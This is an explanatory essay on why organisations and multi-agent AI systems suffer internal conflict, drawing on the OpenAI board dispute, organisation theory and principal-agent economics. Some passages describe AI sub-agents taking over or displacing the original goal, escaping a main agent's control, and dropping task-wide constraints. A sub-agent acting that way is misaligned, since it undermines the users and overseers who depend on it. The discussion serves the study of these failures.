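# The causes of internal conflict in organisations and multi-agent AI systems

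## What internal conflict is, and when a group can be treated as one agent

Internal conflict occurs when the interests or goals of a system's parts clash with each other, or with those of the whole, in a way that distorts what the system does. A system here is any whole made of parts that ought to serve some overall goal, such as a firm, an organism, a team of AI agents or a single AI model. A part is any component that can affect the result, such as a department, a gene or one agent in the team. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied such conflict for decades, and it now matters to AI developers too, because they build systems in which several agents hand work to one another.

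On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, had helped to organise the vote. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned, that Microsoft, then the largest investor, moved to hire Altman, and that within days Sutskever signed a petition for Altman's return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Altman was reinstated after five days.

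Sutskever later told a court that without his change of sides "the company would be destroyed". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her own role. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Neither is a disinterested witness, since Sutskever holds OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion and both have since founded AI companies of their own.

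### Internal conflict and unity of purpose

The definition above follows Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which uses the term "intrasystem goal conflict". The textbook uses OpenAI as one of its examples, listing the 2023 dispute and two earlier ones.

In 2017 a power struggle at OpenAI led to Musk's exit and left Altman as the main leader. According to Altman, Musk wanted "total control" of any for-profit arm at the start and promised to give some of it up later, but Altman did not believe him (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). When Musk left in February 2018, he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. The textbook dates the other dispute to 2020, when disagreements led some employees to leave and found Anthropic, now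 a rival AI company. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* puts the departure of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2021. Before he left, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to a press account that the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

Hendrycks explains all three disputes, along with conflicts inside organisms, with a single evolutionary idea: information that gets itself copied, such as a gene, can have interests that diverge from those of the larger thing that contains it. This explanation works for genes but fits OpenAI badly, since Musk and Altman fell out over who would control a company, and their dispute didn't depend on copying or inheritance. The definition doesn't need the evolutionary explanation, and selection looks more like one of several causes of internal conflict.

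The opposite of internal conflict is unity of purpose, which Hendrycks says a system has when there is alignment at all levels of its internal organisation. He takes the idea from Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol. Biologists often describe an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal, for example by saying that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. The university's page on Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* calls this "agential thinking". Okasha came to the idea of unity of purpose by asking when such thinking is legitimate.

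*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) answers this by distinguishing functions from goals. Individual traits have functions, so a biologist can say what a wing is for without knowing anything about the rest of the bird, whereas wanting and trying belong to the whole animal. Saying that a swallow wants something therefore assumes that its traits all evolved to serve one overall goal, its fitness. Okasha models this unity of purpose on the human case, where a person's goals have to cohere, or at least not plainly contradict one another, and the person's actions have to further those goals. Someone who means to save for a house but gambles the money away fails to meet the second condition.

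Okasha's example of partial disunity is an ant that carries a parasite, the liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, and the fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Meanwhile the ant's foraging still serves the ant. Each behaviour has an explanation, but a biologist who asks what the ant as a whole is trying to do will not understand what they see. (Genes within one organism can pull apart in a similar way.)

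Okasha treats unity as a matter of degree. People tolerate minor lapses in one another's unity, and it becomes impossible to say what somebody is after only when the lapses are many or large. This standard is more usable than Hendrycks's "all levels", which hardly any large firm would meet. Okasha adds that organisms meet the standard as well as they do because evolution has given them mechanisms that suppress conflict among their parts, which a group cannot count on having. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises Okasha's account as saying that organisms exhibit unity of purpose readily and generally, while genes and groups do not.

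### Treating a group as a single chooser

People talk about groups as agents, as in "Microsoft wants" or "Moscow decided". Such talk rests on the unitary actor assumption, which Hendrycks describes as treating a group as a single entity whose leader cares only about the welfare of the whole. The assumption makes groups far easier to model, and Hendrycks also adopts it for AI agents when discussing how conflict might arise between them.

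In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) examined what analysts can miss when they treat a group as one agent. He started with how analysts explained the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. They treated the state as one actor with one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and a single estimate of the consequences of each. They then explained an act by finding the goal that made it reasonable. Two specialists at the RAND Corporation considered the possible Soviet objectives this way. They rejected the idea that the Soviets were probing American intentions, for instance, because the Soviets were also installing a more expensive and more visible type of missile than a probe would require.

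Allison contrasts this picture with two others. A government may be a collection of large organisations, each following its standard procedures, so that what looks like a choice is their combined output. Or it may be a set of officials who bargain, so that the result is something none of them chose. He illustrates this with a chess game that an observer watches on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The observer naturally assumes that a single player is trying to win. But suppose a black rook's move helps to lose a black knight, brings the black side no gain, and leaves the rook as the main guardian of the palace. After a few games like that, the observer might suspect that several players with separate aims share power over the pieces.

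Treating a group as a single agent can lead observers to invent a purpose for it. In Allison's example, the American press puzzled over why the Soviet Union was paying for an anti-ballistic missile system while pursuing better relations with the United States. People look for a single objective behind both policies only if they have already assumed that a single agent chose them. Observers could make the same mistake about OpenAI's five days. The company fired its chief executive, its board discussed a merger with Anthropic, and then the company rehired him. No sensible objective explains all three actions. The sequence makes sense once the board, the staff and Microsoft are treated as separate players, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a clear explanation of the firing.

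Allison called the single-chooser model fruitful for many purposes and did not want to abolish it. His own alternatives have drawn heavy criticism. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historian Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* and held that the book still did not explain the crisis. The contrast between the models is safer to use as a prompt to ask who inside a group is choosing than as a theory of what happened in 1962.

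### Clashing goals, differing beliefs and plain muddle

A group can also act incoherently when its parts agree on goals. Allison's description of the single chooser helps distinguish the possible causes, because a group may lack any of the features he lists.

- **Clash of goals:** two founders each want to run the company.
- **Disagreement about facts:** two engineers both want a safe launch, and only one of them believes the seal will hold.
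- **Failure to coordinate:** two colleagues each leave it to the other to book the room, and nobody books it.

Only the founders are in internal conflict in the sense defined above. The difference matters because the remedies differ. A test of the seal can settle the engineers' dispute, and a rule about who books rooms ends the muddle, but neither evidence nor a rule will make the two founders want the same thing. The management scholar Pondy (1967) warns in *Organizational Conflict* that although better communication resolves a quarrel based on misunderstanding, more openness may only make matters worse when the true positions are opposed.

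The OpenAI affair seems to have been a mixture of these kinds of conflict. London Review of Books' *Alignment Problems* reports that commentators at the time described two tribes within the company, which suggests a conflict over goals. Later testimony suggests that the dispute was at least partly about the consequences of firing Altman. Murati shared much of Sutskever's complaint about Altman but opposed the firing because of what she thought it would do to the company, and Sutskever reversed himself when he came to expect the same result. There was also some muddle, and Sutskever conceded that the process "seemed rushed". Most real disputes are probably similar mixtures, and it helps to ask how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone had the same information and a common plan.

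### Conflict before anyone quarrels

Pondy noticed that writers on organisations used the word "conflict" to mean scarce resources, hostile feelings, an awareness of being at odds, or open fights. He arranged these as stages of a conflict episode instead of choosing one as the definition.

1. **Latent conflict** is the underlying condition. Pondy reduces a long list of such conditions to competition for scarce resources, drives for autonomy, and divergence between the goals of subunits.
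2. **Perceived conflict** begins when the parties become aware that they are at odds.
3. **Felt conflict** begins when it becomes personal and makes them tense or hostile.
4. **Manifest conflict** is behaviour: one party knowingly blocks what another is trying to achieve.
5. **The aftermath** is what the episode leaves behind, and it shapes the next one.

An episode need not pass through every stage. The parties may settle a conflict before anyone acts on it, perceive one that has no basis, or never perceive one that exists. Pondy says this last case happens because people push mildly threatening conflicts out of mind, and because organisations face more conflicts than they have time for and attend to the few that have a routine solution.

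At OpenAI, the open stage of the conflict lasted five days, and the earlier stages lasted much longer. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that he had compiled a 52-page document of evidence against Altman at the board's request. The underlying condition looks like Pondy's drive for autonomy, in which one party tries to control an activity and another tries to prevent that control. Gold and Delouya note testimony from board members and executives about Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. Afterwards, Sutskever lost his board seat and left the company in May 2024, and people were still testifying about the 2017 dispute nine years after it happened.

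Pondy's scheme has limits outside human organisations. His manifest conflict requires a party to know that it is frustrating another, and genes cannot know this. It is also unclear how far his stages of perceived and felt conflict apply to AI agents. The latent stage does carry over, because the conditions for conflict can exist and do damage without an observable quarrel.

Conflict can be useful to an organisation, as Pondy argued in 1967. In *Reflections on Organizational Conflict*, Pondy (1989) went further and suggested that conflict, not cooperation, is the normal state. This is why the definition of internal conflict includes distortion of what the system does. It therefore excludes a board that questions its chief executive closely, since that is part of the board's job.

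### Principals, delegates and sub-agents

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Economists use the word more narrowly, for someone who carries out a task on another's behalf. "Delegate" is a clearer name for this role, and the party who assigns the task is usually called the "principal". One person can be both. Altman, for example, was the board's delegate and the principal of the executives under him.

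The same chain appears in a language-model team, a group of AI agents that run on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), have roles and exchange messages as they work on one task. A supervisor agent divides the work and assigns the pieces to sub-agents, so it is both the human user's delegate and the sub-agents' principal. In his textbook, Hendrycks warns that sub-agents might take over the original goal and replace it with their own, and compares this to a political coup, after which a state's goals usually change. He argues by analogy and gives no experimental evidence.

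Internal conflict has six main causes, and more than one can operate at once. When a system divides its goal, each part may pursue its share at the expense of the rest. A delegate may pursue its own aims when its principal cannot monitor it. Equals compete for the same reward or leave the work to each other. Parts that would all gain from a deal may fail to reach one because they hold private information or cannot make believable promises. Status, group loyalty and unclear roles set people in teams against one another. When some parts spread or survive better than others, selection can favour those that serve themselves over those that serve the whole.

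## How dividing a goal into sub-goals sets parts against each other

A firm divides its work because nobody can attend to all of it. James March and Herbert Simon built much of *Organizations* (1958), a founding book of organisation theory, around this limit. Because a manager can keep only a few features of a problem in mind, the firm splits its overall goal into narrower sub-goals for its parts, and splits those again until each is small enough for someone to handle. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and Organizations* that this helps because people have fewer things to watch when their tasks depend less on one another.

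Sub-goals usually still depend on each other to some extent, and this dependence causes conflict. A sales manager wins a customer by promising delivery on Friday, and the production manager then has to interrupt a long, cheap production run to make the order. Each has served their own sub-goal and made the other's harder to reach, although neither has lied, shirked or acted out of dislike.

### When a goal divides cleanly

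Suppose that a firm has two parts. Part 1 makes a choice, x₁, and earns a score, s₁. Part 2 chooses x₂ and earns s₂. The firm's overall result, G, is the sum of the two scores. In the easy case, each score depends only on that part's own choice:

G = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂)

A goal of this form is separable, meaning that if each part maximises its own score without considering the other, the total is also maximised. Two shops in distant towns, with separate customers and stock, nearly meet this condition.

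Now let each score depend on both choices:

G = s₁(x₁, x₂) + s₂(x₁, x₂)

When part 1 changes x₁ a little, G changes by the change in s₁ plus the change in s₂. Part 1 stops adjusting x₁ once no further change would raise s₁, but the firm needs it to stop where no further change would raise s₁ + s₂. These points generally differ because part 1 has no reason to count its effect on s₂. Maximising each part's score therefore maximises G only if that effect is zero or somebody rewrites the scores to include it. The same reasoning holds for any number of parts.

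One test for trouble is whether each part's best choice depends on what the others do. If it does, the goal is not separable. But a division can pass this test and still do harm. Suppose a noisy workshop makes the call centre next door lose five calls for every hour it runs. The workshop's manager would pick the same hours whatever the call centre did, but would still run the machines too long, because the lost calls count against the call centre's score rather than the workshop's.

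### Two divisions and an internal price

Economists use a standard example to calculate the damage. A firm's supplying division makes a product, and its selling division sells it to customers. The number of units customers buy is 10 minus the price. Each unit costs 2 to make, and selling costs nothing.

If one person runs the whole firm, the profit is (price − 2) × (10 − price). A price of 5 or 7 earns 15 and a price of 6 earns 16, so the firm charges 6 and sells 4 units.

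Now suppose that each division has its own manager, who maximises that division's profit, and that the supplying manager sets the internal price the selling division pays. The selling manager treats this price as a cost, so her most profitable price to customers is halfway between it and 10, the price at which nobody buys. The supplying manager knows this and sets the internal price that earns his division the most. He would earn 7.5 at an internal price of 5 or 7, and 8 at a price of 6, so he charges 6. The selling manager then charges customers 8 and sells 2 units.

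| Arrangement | Internal price | Customer price | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Seller's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | none | 6 | 4 | n/a | n/a | 16 |
| Supplier sets the internal price | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Internal price equals cost | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The firm has lost a quarter of its profit, and its customers pay a higher price and buy fewer units. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each division adds its own margin to the price. The selling manager's profit does not include the effect of her price on the supplying division. If she cut her price from 8 to 7, she would sell 3 units, her profit would fall from 4 to 3, and the supplying division's profit would rise from 8 to 12. The firm would gain 3, but she would look worse for making the cut.

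The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the general remedy in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). If the product has no outside market, the firm should set the internal price equal to the cost of making one more unit, which here is 2. The selling manager then faces the firm's true cost, so the selling price that is best for her is also best for the firm, and joint profit returns to 16.

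But the supplying division now makes 4 units and shows no profit. If headquarters judges its manager on profit, he has a strong reason to resist. He might, for instance, claim that each unit costs 4. At an internal price of 4, the selling division would buy 3 units and charge 7 for each, and he would earn 6 again.

A fixed payment can soften this. Suppose the internal price stays at 2 and the selling division also pays the supplying division a flat yearly sum. Any sum between 8 and 12 leaves both divisions better off than when the internal price was 6. The managers still have to agree on a sum within that range, and each will want a different one. But the flat sum doesn't change the cost of an extra unit, so the firm sells 4 units and earns 16 whichever sum they choose.

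### How people come to care about a sub-goal

The managers in this example pursue divisional profit because the firm judges them on it. March and Simon thought that people would become attached to their unit's sub-goal even without such an incentive, for three reasons. People notice what fits their existing picture of a problem and explain away the rest. They talk mostly to colleagues in the same unit, who share that picture. The division of labour also determines what information reaches them. Sales staff, for example, hear from customers all day but rarely from the factory.

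Simon tested part of this with DeWitt Dearborn in *Selective Perception* (1958). They gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long case study about a steel firm and asked each to name the firm's most important problem. The instructions told them to take the viewpoint of the whole company, but five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with only five of the other 17. The sample was very small and came from a single employer. The study also can't show whether working in sales shaped the executives' answers or whether people who already think about customers choose sales jobs.

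March and Simon expected conflict between units that must make a decision jointly and also differ in their goals or in how they see the facts. Attachment to a sub-goal is therefore not enough to cause conflict by itself. Units need to decide jointly when the overall goal cannot be divided into independent parts, for example when two departments draw on one budget or one department's schedule depends on another's.

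March and Simon also predicted that top managers would define nearly all disputes as problems of analysis, including those that are really about goals. Open bargaining between departments strains the hierarchy because it means admitting that people inside the firm want different things. If this is right, firms will often commission another study when they need to decide whose goal takes priority.

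In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March asked why firms don't fall apart if their departments have conflicting sub-goals. They answered that firms mostly leave the conflict unresolved, which they called quasi-resolution. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists quasi-resolution with uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organisational learning as features of a firm that researchers can measure in simulations of Cyert and March's theory.

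Quasi-resolution works in several ways at once. Under local rationality, each department deals with a limited set of problems in terms of its own few goals, and nobody checks whether the separate solutions fit together. Departments also aim for acceptable results rather than the best possible ones, which leaves room for other departments to meet their goals. In the pricing example, a selling manager who needed a profit of only 3 could charge 7 and still meet her target, and the firm would earn 15 rather than 12. Firms also attend to conflicting goals in turn. A firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers with special orders does one for a while and then the other, so it never has to compare them.

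Attending to goals in turn explains some behaviour that looks senseless from outside, such as cutting costs a few months after an expensive push for better service. The method depends on spare resources, which Cyert and March called organisational slack. A firm with full warehouses and cash in the bank can let departments pursue their own goals. In a bad year, it faces all their demands at once, and old conflicts come into the open.

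Cyert and March backed their theory with case studies and computer models of particular decisions. In the best-known test, a few simple rules predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the cent in one department of a large store. This is good evidence that a department can run on local rules, but it provides little evidence of how much the rest of the store lost as a result.

### Specialised departments and the work of integrating them

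A firm could try to avoid these conflicts by making its departments more alike. In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) studied what a firm would lose by doing this. They called the differences in outlook between departments "differentiation" and the quality of collaboration between them "integration", and asked how successful firms achieved both.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch first studied six plastics firms, then added two in consumer foods and two in containers. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, the data on the first six came from questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. Lawrence and Lorsch compared each firm's sales, production and research departments by how formal they were, how far ahead their people looked, which goals they cared about, and whether they put the task or good relations first.

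People in different departments thought differently, in ways that suited their work. Research scientists looked years ahead, production managers wanted the plant to run efficiently this week, and sales staff worried about targets and competitors. Research scientists who thought like production managers would probably do worse research. The most successful firms kept the differences their markets and technology required and also got the departments to work together.

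Lawrence and Lorsch also wrote up the ten-firm study for managers, in an article that a website later reposted under the unrelated title *Houskeeping Manager Job Duties for Healthcare Solutions Group* (2021). They describe the two needs as "essentially antagonistic", since a firm can usually get more of one only by giving up some of the other. They propose an integrator, a person or department whose job is to settle the disputes that arise as specialist departments do their own work. Product managers and project leaders are examples.

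The more a firm's departments differed, the more integrating machinery it seemed to need. In plastics, where technology changed fastest and departments differed most, five of the six firms had a full integrating department. In foods, the firm with scattered integrating roles integrated its departments better than the firm with a full integrating department. Of the two container firms, the one with the better record had no integrators and left coordination to line managers, while the other had a full integrating department and a good deal of trouble. Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that this department was getting in the way, but a comparison of two firms can't rule out that the firm set it up in response to the trouble.

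Integrators in well-integrated firms had influence with other managers because they knew both the market and the research, while those in the firms that struggled relied on rank. One research manager said, "If we can't get their approval, we have to shut up." Some integrators had also taken on one department's outlook. Scientists complained that theirs were so busy with day-to-day matters that they never looked ahead. These integrators in effect shared the sales department's outlook, so research had to argue with them as well as with sales.

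A formal role also helped. In an electronics company, an engineering supervisor took it on himself to coordinate engineering with production. The production staff thought he was intruding and often rebuffed him, so he could do little more than pass information back and forth. The article recommends giving integrators an official title and rewarding them for the performance of the whole product rather than for their own work. Such a reward would make at least one person's evaluation reflect how each department's work affects the others.

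Across the ten firms, better integration was associated with faster growth and higher profits. This is a correlation in a small sample, and the causation could run the other way, since departments in a growing firm have less to fight over. *On the Measurement of the Environment* (Tosi, Aldag and Storey, 1973) also found that scores on Lawrence and Lorsch's uncertainty questionnaire correlated only weakly with the volatility of firms' markets and technology. Lawrence and Lorsch's account of what different departments care about is more convincing than any precise claim about how much integration an industry needs.

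### A sub-agent that cares only about stairs

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant raise the same problem for AI in *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They imagine an AI agent that designs and builds houses. To build a house efficiently, the agent may have to work on the stairs separately. But if it hands this job to a sub-agent whose only goal is stairs, the sub-agent has no reason to leave space for a kitchen or money for a roof.

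Demski and Garrabrant say sub-goals should "point back" robustly to the main goal, so that a sub-agent building stairs pursues good stairs only in the context of a house. This is hard to arrange without duplicating work. A sub-agent that understood everything about the house would know which stairs suited it, but the builder would then contain a second house-builder, and dividing the task would have saved no work. March and Simon's managers face the same choice. They can attend to the whole, which is too much for one person, or to a part, which leaves out what happens elsewhere.

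Demski and Garrabrant consider avoiding this by giving the sub-agent no goal of its own. The builder would search through possible staircases and pick one, without creating anything that has stairs as its goal. They doubt that this will always work, because a powerful enough search may find solutions that pursue goals. They also warn against designs in which the main agent controls its sub-agents by being cleverer than they are, because these fail if a sub-agent improves faster than the main agent.

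They are more hopeful about sub-goals that a designer or an AI system sets out explicitly. They think this case looks solvable for anyone who knows how to delegate goals robustly. It includes language-model teams, where the supervisor typically writes each sub-agent's instructions in plain language. But robust delegation is difficult. A supervisor might tell one sub-agent to make a web page load faster and another to add security checks, without telling either about the other's job. Each could then succeed by undoing the other's work. In experiments, sub-agents have dropped constraints that applied to the whole task.

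Sub-goals can conflict even when one organisation controls every agent, which is the case Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They expect business units to automate their work separately, and then to find that an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with others that grant computer access and set up payroll. In one of the six kinds of failure they identify, each agent pursues an objective that is reasonable by itself, but the combined result is poor. Their report explains how to find such risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

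### Scoring a part by what the team would lose without it

Engineers who train teams of learning agents have a technical remedy, the difference reward. It scores each part by comparing the team's result with the result the team would have had without that part:

Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without part i)

The calculation holds everyone else's choices fixed, so the second term stays the same whatever part i does. Any change that raises the part's score therefore raises the team's result by the same amount. The score includes the part's effect on everyone else, which the selling manager's profit left out. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). They called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

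Suppose two delivery robots can each go to one of two parcels, one worth 10 and the other 6. If each robot scores the value of the parcel it goes to, both go to the more valuable one, and the team earns 10. Difference rewards instead score each robot by how much it adds to the team's result. When both go to the more valuable parcel, each scores 0, because the other would have delivered it anyway. A robot that switches to the parcel worth 6 raises the team's result to 16 and scores 6, so it has a reason to switch.

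Scoring every robot on the whole team's result would also align their incentives. But in a team of a hundred, nearly all the variation in that score comes from the other ninety-nine, so a robot that is learning can hardly tell whether its own action helped. Subtracting from each robot's score the result the team would have had without it removes much of this noise.

Difference rewards ensure that no part gains by hurting the team, but they don't get several parts to change course together. Suppose the two robots are instead each carrying a small parcel worth 3, while a crate worth 20 needs both of them to lift it. A robot that goes to the crate alone achieves nothing, and its score drops from 3 to 0. Neither robot switches, so the team stays at 6 when it could have had 20.

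Difference rewards also require knowing what would have happened without the part. In a simulation, an engineer can delete one robot and run the calculation again. In a firm or a software project, colleagues would have behaved differently if someone had been absent, and nobody can rerun the year to find out how. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) avoids reruns by training a central network to estimate how much each agent's action contributed. The method was tested on units fighting small battles in the video game StarCraft. Its estimates are only as good as the network, and, like difference rewards in general, it relies on the team's result measuring what its owner wants.

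Difference rewards can also add up to more than the team has earned. In the two-division firm, removing either division leaves nothing to sell, so at the best price each would score the full profit of 16, for a total of 32. Software parts don't have to be paid their scores, but a firm that used difference rewards to pay its managers would have to give each a small fixed fraction of the score, which here amounts to ordinary profit-sharing.

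The main obstacle to using difference rewards in language-model teams is that a supervisor assigning work through written instructions gives out no scores. A difference reward can therefore shape the sub-agents' behaviour only if a developer has already trained them with it on tasks where the team's result could be measured.

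## How delegation creates conflict between principal and delegate

In the two-division firm, the supplying manager could gain by claiming that a unit cost 4 to make when it cost 2. Headquarters leaves production to him because he knows the factory better than anyone else, and for the same reason it can't easily check his claim. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It arises when a principal hands a task to a delegate who wants something different, and who can act unobserved or know things the principal doesn't.

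### How the loss comes about

Suppose a firm sends a salesman to win a contract worth 120. His chance of winning is 0.8 if he prepares thoroughly and 0.5 if he doesn't. Preparing takes time and effort that he values at 12. The firm wants him to prepare, because this raises the expected value of his visit from 60 to 96. But it can see only whether he wins the contract, which doesn't show whether he prepared, since he could win without preparing or lose despite it.

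The firm therefore has to tie his pay to the result. His pay cannot fall below zero, so the firm pays him nothing if he fails and a bonus, b, if he succeeds. He will prepare if this leaves him at least as well off as not preparing:

0.8b − 12 ≥ 0.5b

The bonus must be at least 40. At 40, the firm expects to keep 0.8 × (120 − 40) = 64. It expects to keep 60 if it offers no bonus and he doesn't prepare, so the bonus is worth paying.

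If preparing costs him 15 instead, the bonus must be 50, and the firm would keep only 0.8 × (120 − 50) = 56. The firm does better by offering no bonus and accepting an unprepared salesman.

| | Preparing costs 12 | Preparing costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain if he doesn't prepare | 60 | 60 |
| Joint gain if he prepares | 84 | 81 |
| Smallest bonus that gets him to prepare | 40 | 50 |
| What the firm keeps if it pays that bonus | 64 | 56 |
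| What he gains from the bonus, after his costs | 20 | 25 |
| What the firm keeps with no bonus | 60 | 60 |

Preparing is worthwhile at any cost up to 36, but the firm stops paying for it once the cost passes 13.5. At a cost of 15, the salesman doesn't prepare, so the joint gain is 60 instead of 81. This shortfall is an agency loss, the gap between the result the principal wanted and the result that delegation produces. At a cost of 12, the salesman prepares, but the firm pays him 20 more than his effort costs him, a surplus economists call an agency rent.

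The loss needs both a difference of interests and something hidden. If the firm could watch the salesman prepare, it could pay him 15 for doing so and nothing otherwise, and it would keep the full 81. He would still dislike the work. If the firm couldn't watch him but he enjoyed preparing, he would do it without a bonus. (He might still forget to mention something he had learned about the client, but that would be muddle rather than conflict.)

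The firm could also avoid the loss if the salesman were willing to risk his own money. When preparing costs 15, it could pay him 25 for winning and charge him 25 for losing. The difference is still 50, so he prepares. His expected pay is 15, and the firm again keeps 81. But many delegates don't have 25 to lose, and cautious ones want extra pay for taking the risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a formula for the cost of this risk, which for a single measured task is ½rα²σ², where α is the delegate's share of the measured result, r is how strongly the delegate dislikes risk, and σ² is how much luck affects the measure. Doubling the delegate's share therefore quadruples the cost of the risk.

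The salesman's conduct is hidden from his principal, a problem economists call moral hazard. Hidden information can cause similar harm. Suppose a repair costs a contractor 10 if the fault is simple and 20 if it is serious, and only he can tell which it is. A landlord who needs the repair done either way has to offer 20, so the contractor keeps 10 whenever the fault is simple. Economists call this problem adverse selection when the delegate has the information before the deal is made.

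House sales offer some evidence that delegates do behave this way. An estate agent usually earns a small percentage of the price, so the agent gains very little from holding out for a better offer, even when the client would gain a lot. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005) found that agents sold their own houses for about 4.5% more than their clients' houses. Agents' houses may differ from other people's in ways that sales records don't show, so the figure is only a rough measure of what clients lose.

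### When only some of the work is measurable

The salesman had one task, and the firm could see the result. Most jobs include some work that is easy to measure and some that isn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach whatever is on the test instead.

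Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary will prepare lessons for ten hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides the time between drills, which raise test scores, and discussion, which no test measures. Pupils need both, so let the value of her week be the hours spent on drills multiplied by the hours spent on discussion. The school asks her to split her time evenly, and she does, so the value is 5 × 5 = 25. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. She now works 12 hours, but spends 11 of them on drills and keeps one for discussion out of conscience. Although she is working harder, the value falls to 11 × 1 = 11.

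In such a case it is best for the school not to pay for results at all, even though it can measure one of them well. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that the harder it is to measure the other activities that compete for a delegate's attention, the less a principal should reward the one it can measure. They think this largely explains why firms pay so many employees a fixed wage when the standard theory recommends bonuses.

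They also look for remedies in job design. If one teacher takes the drills and another the discussions, the school can pay the first by results without drawing the second away from her work. In their model, the principal does best by making jobs as different as possible in how measurable they are, and by making one person responsible for each task. The principal can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one. A firm can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during office hours, because the commission already gives her a reason to spend that time selling. It has more reason to forbid errands to a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

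Several facts fit this account. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use outside representatives, when some of the work is hard to measure. Franchise owners face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned shops get no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom collected these facts from other researchers to support a theory they had already built, so the facts are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. In a more direct example, a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

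Managers knew about the problem long before economists modelled it. Kerr (1995), updating a 1975 article, observes in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* that people find out what is rewarded and then do it, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward system may be a sensible way to do so. This seems right where something else, such as professional pride, keeps the unrewarded work going. However, the teacher's one remaining hour of discussion suggests that such motives may preserve little of that work once a bonus rewards other tasks.

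A principal can try to write everything it cares about into a contract, but it will always miss something. A contract to buy peas, for example, may not specify what happens if they arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people are usually incomplete in this way, perhaps unavoidably. They suggest that the economics of incomplete contracts could help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A developer who trains a model to score well on a measurable objective is in much the same position as a principal writing a contract.

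### Several principals with different wishes

A delegate may also answer to more than one principal. Suppose that two product managers share an engineer who has ten hours available. Five hours are worth 40 to either manager, and all ten are worth 60. If the managers act together, each takes five hours on his ordinary salary and gains 40.

Suppose each manager now offers him an hourly bonus. He works for whoever pays more and splits his time evenly if the offers are equal. If both offer 2 an hour, each manager gains 40 − 10 = 30, but a manager who offers slightly more gets all ten hours and gains almost 60 − 20 = 40. The bidding therefore continues until both offer 4, when each gains 20 and neither can do better by raising the offer. The engineer still divides his time evenly, as he would have without a bonus, but the managers have given him half of the 80 that his work is worth to them.

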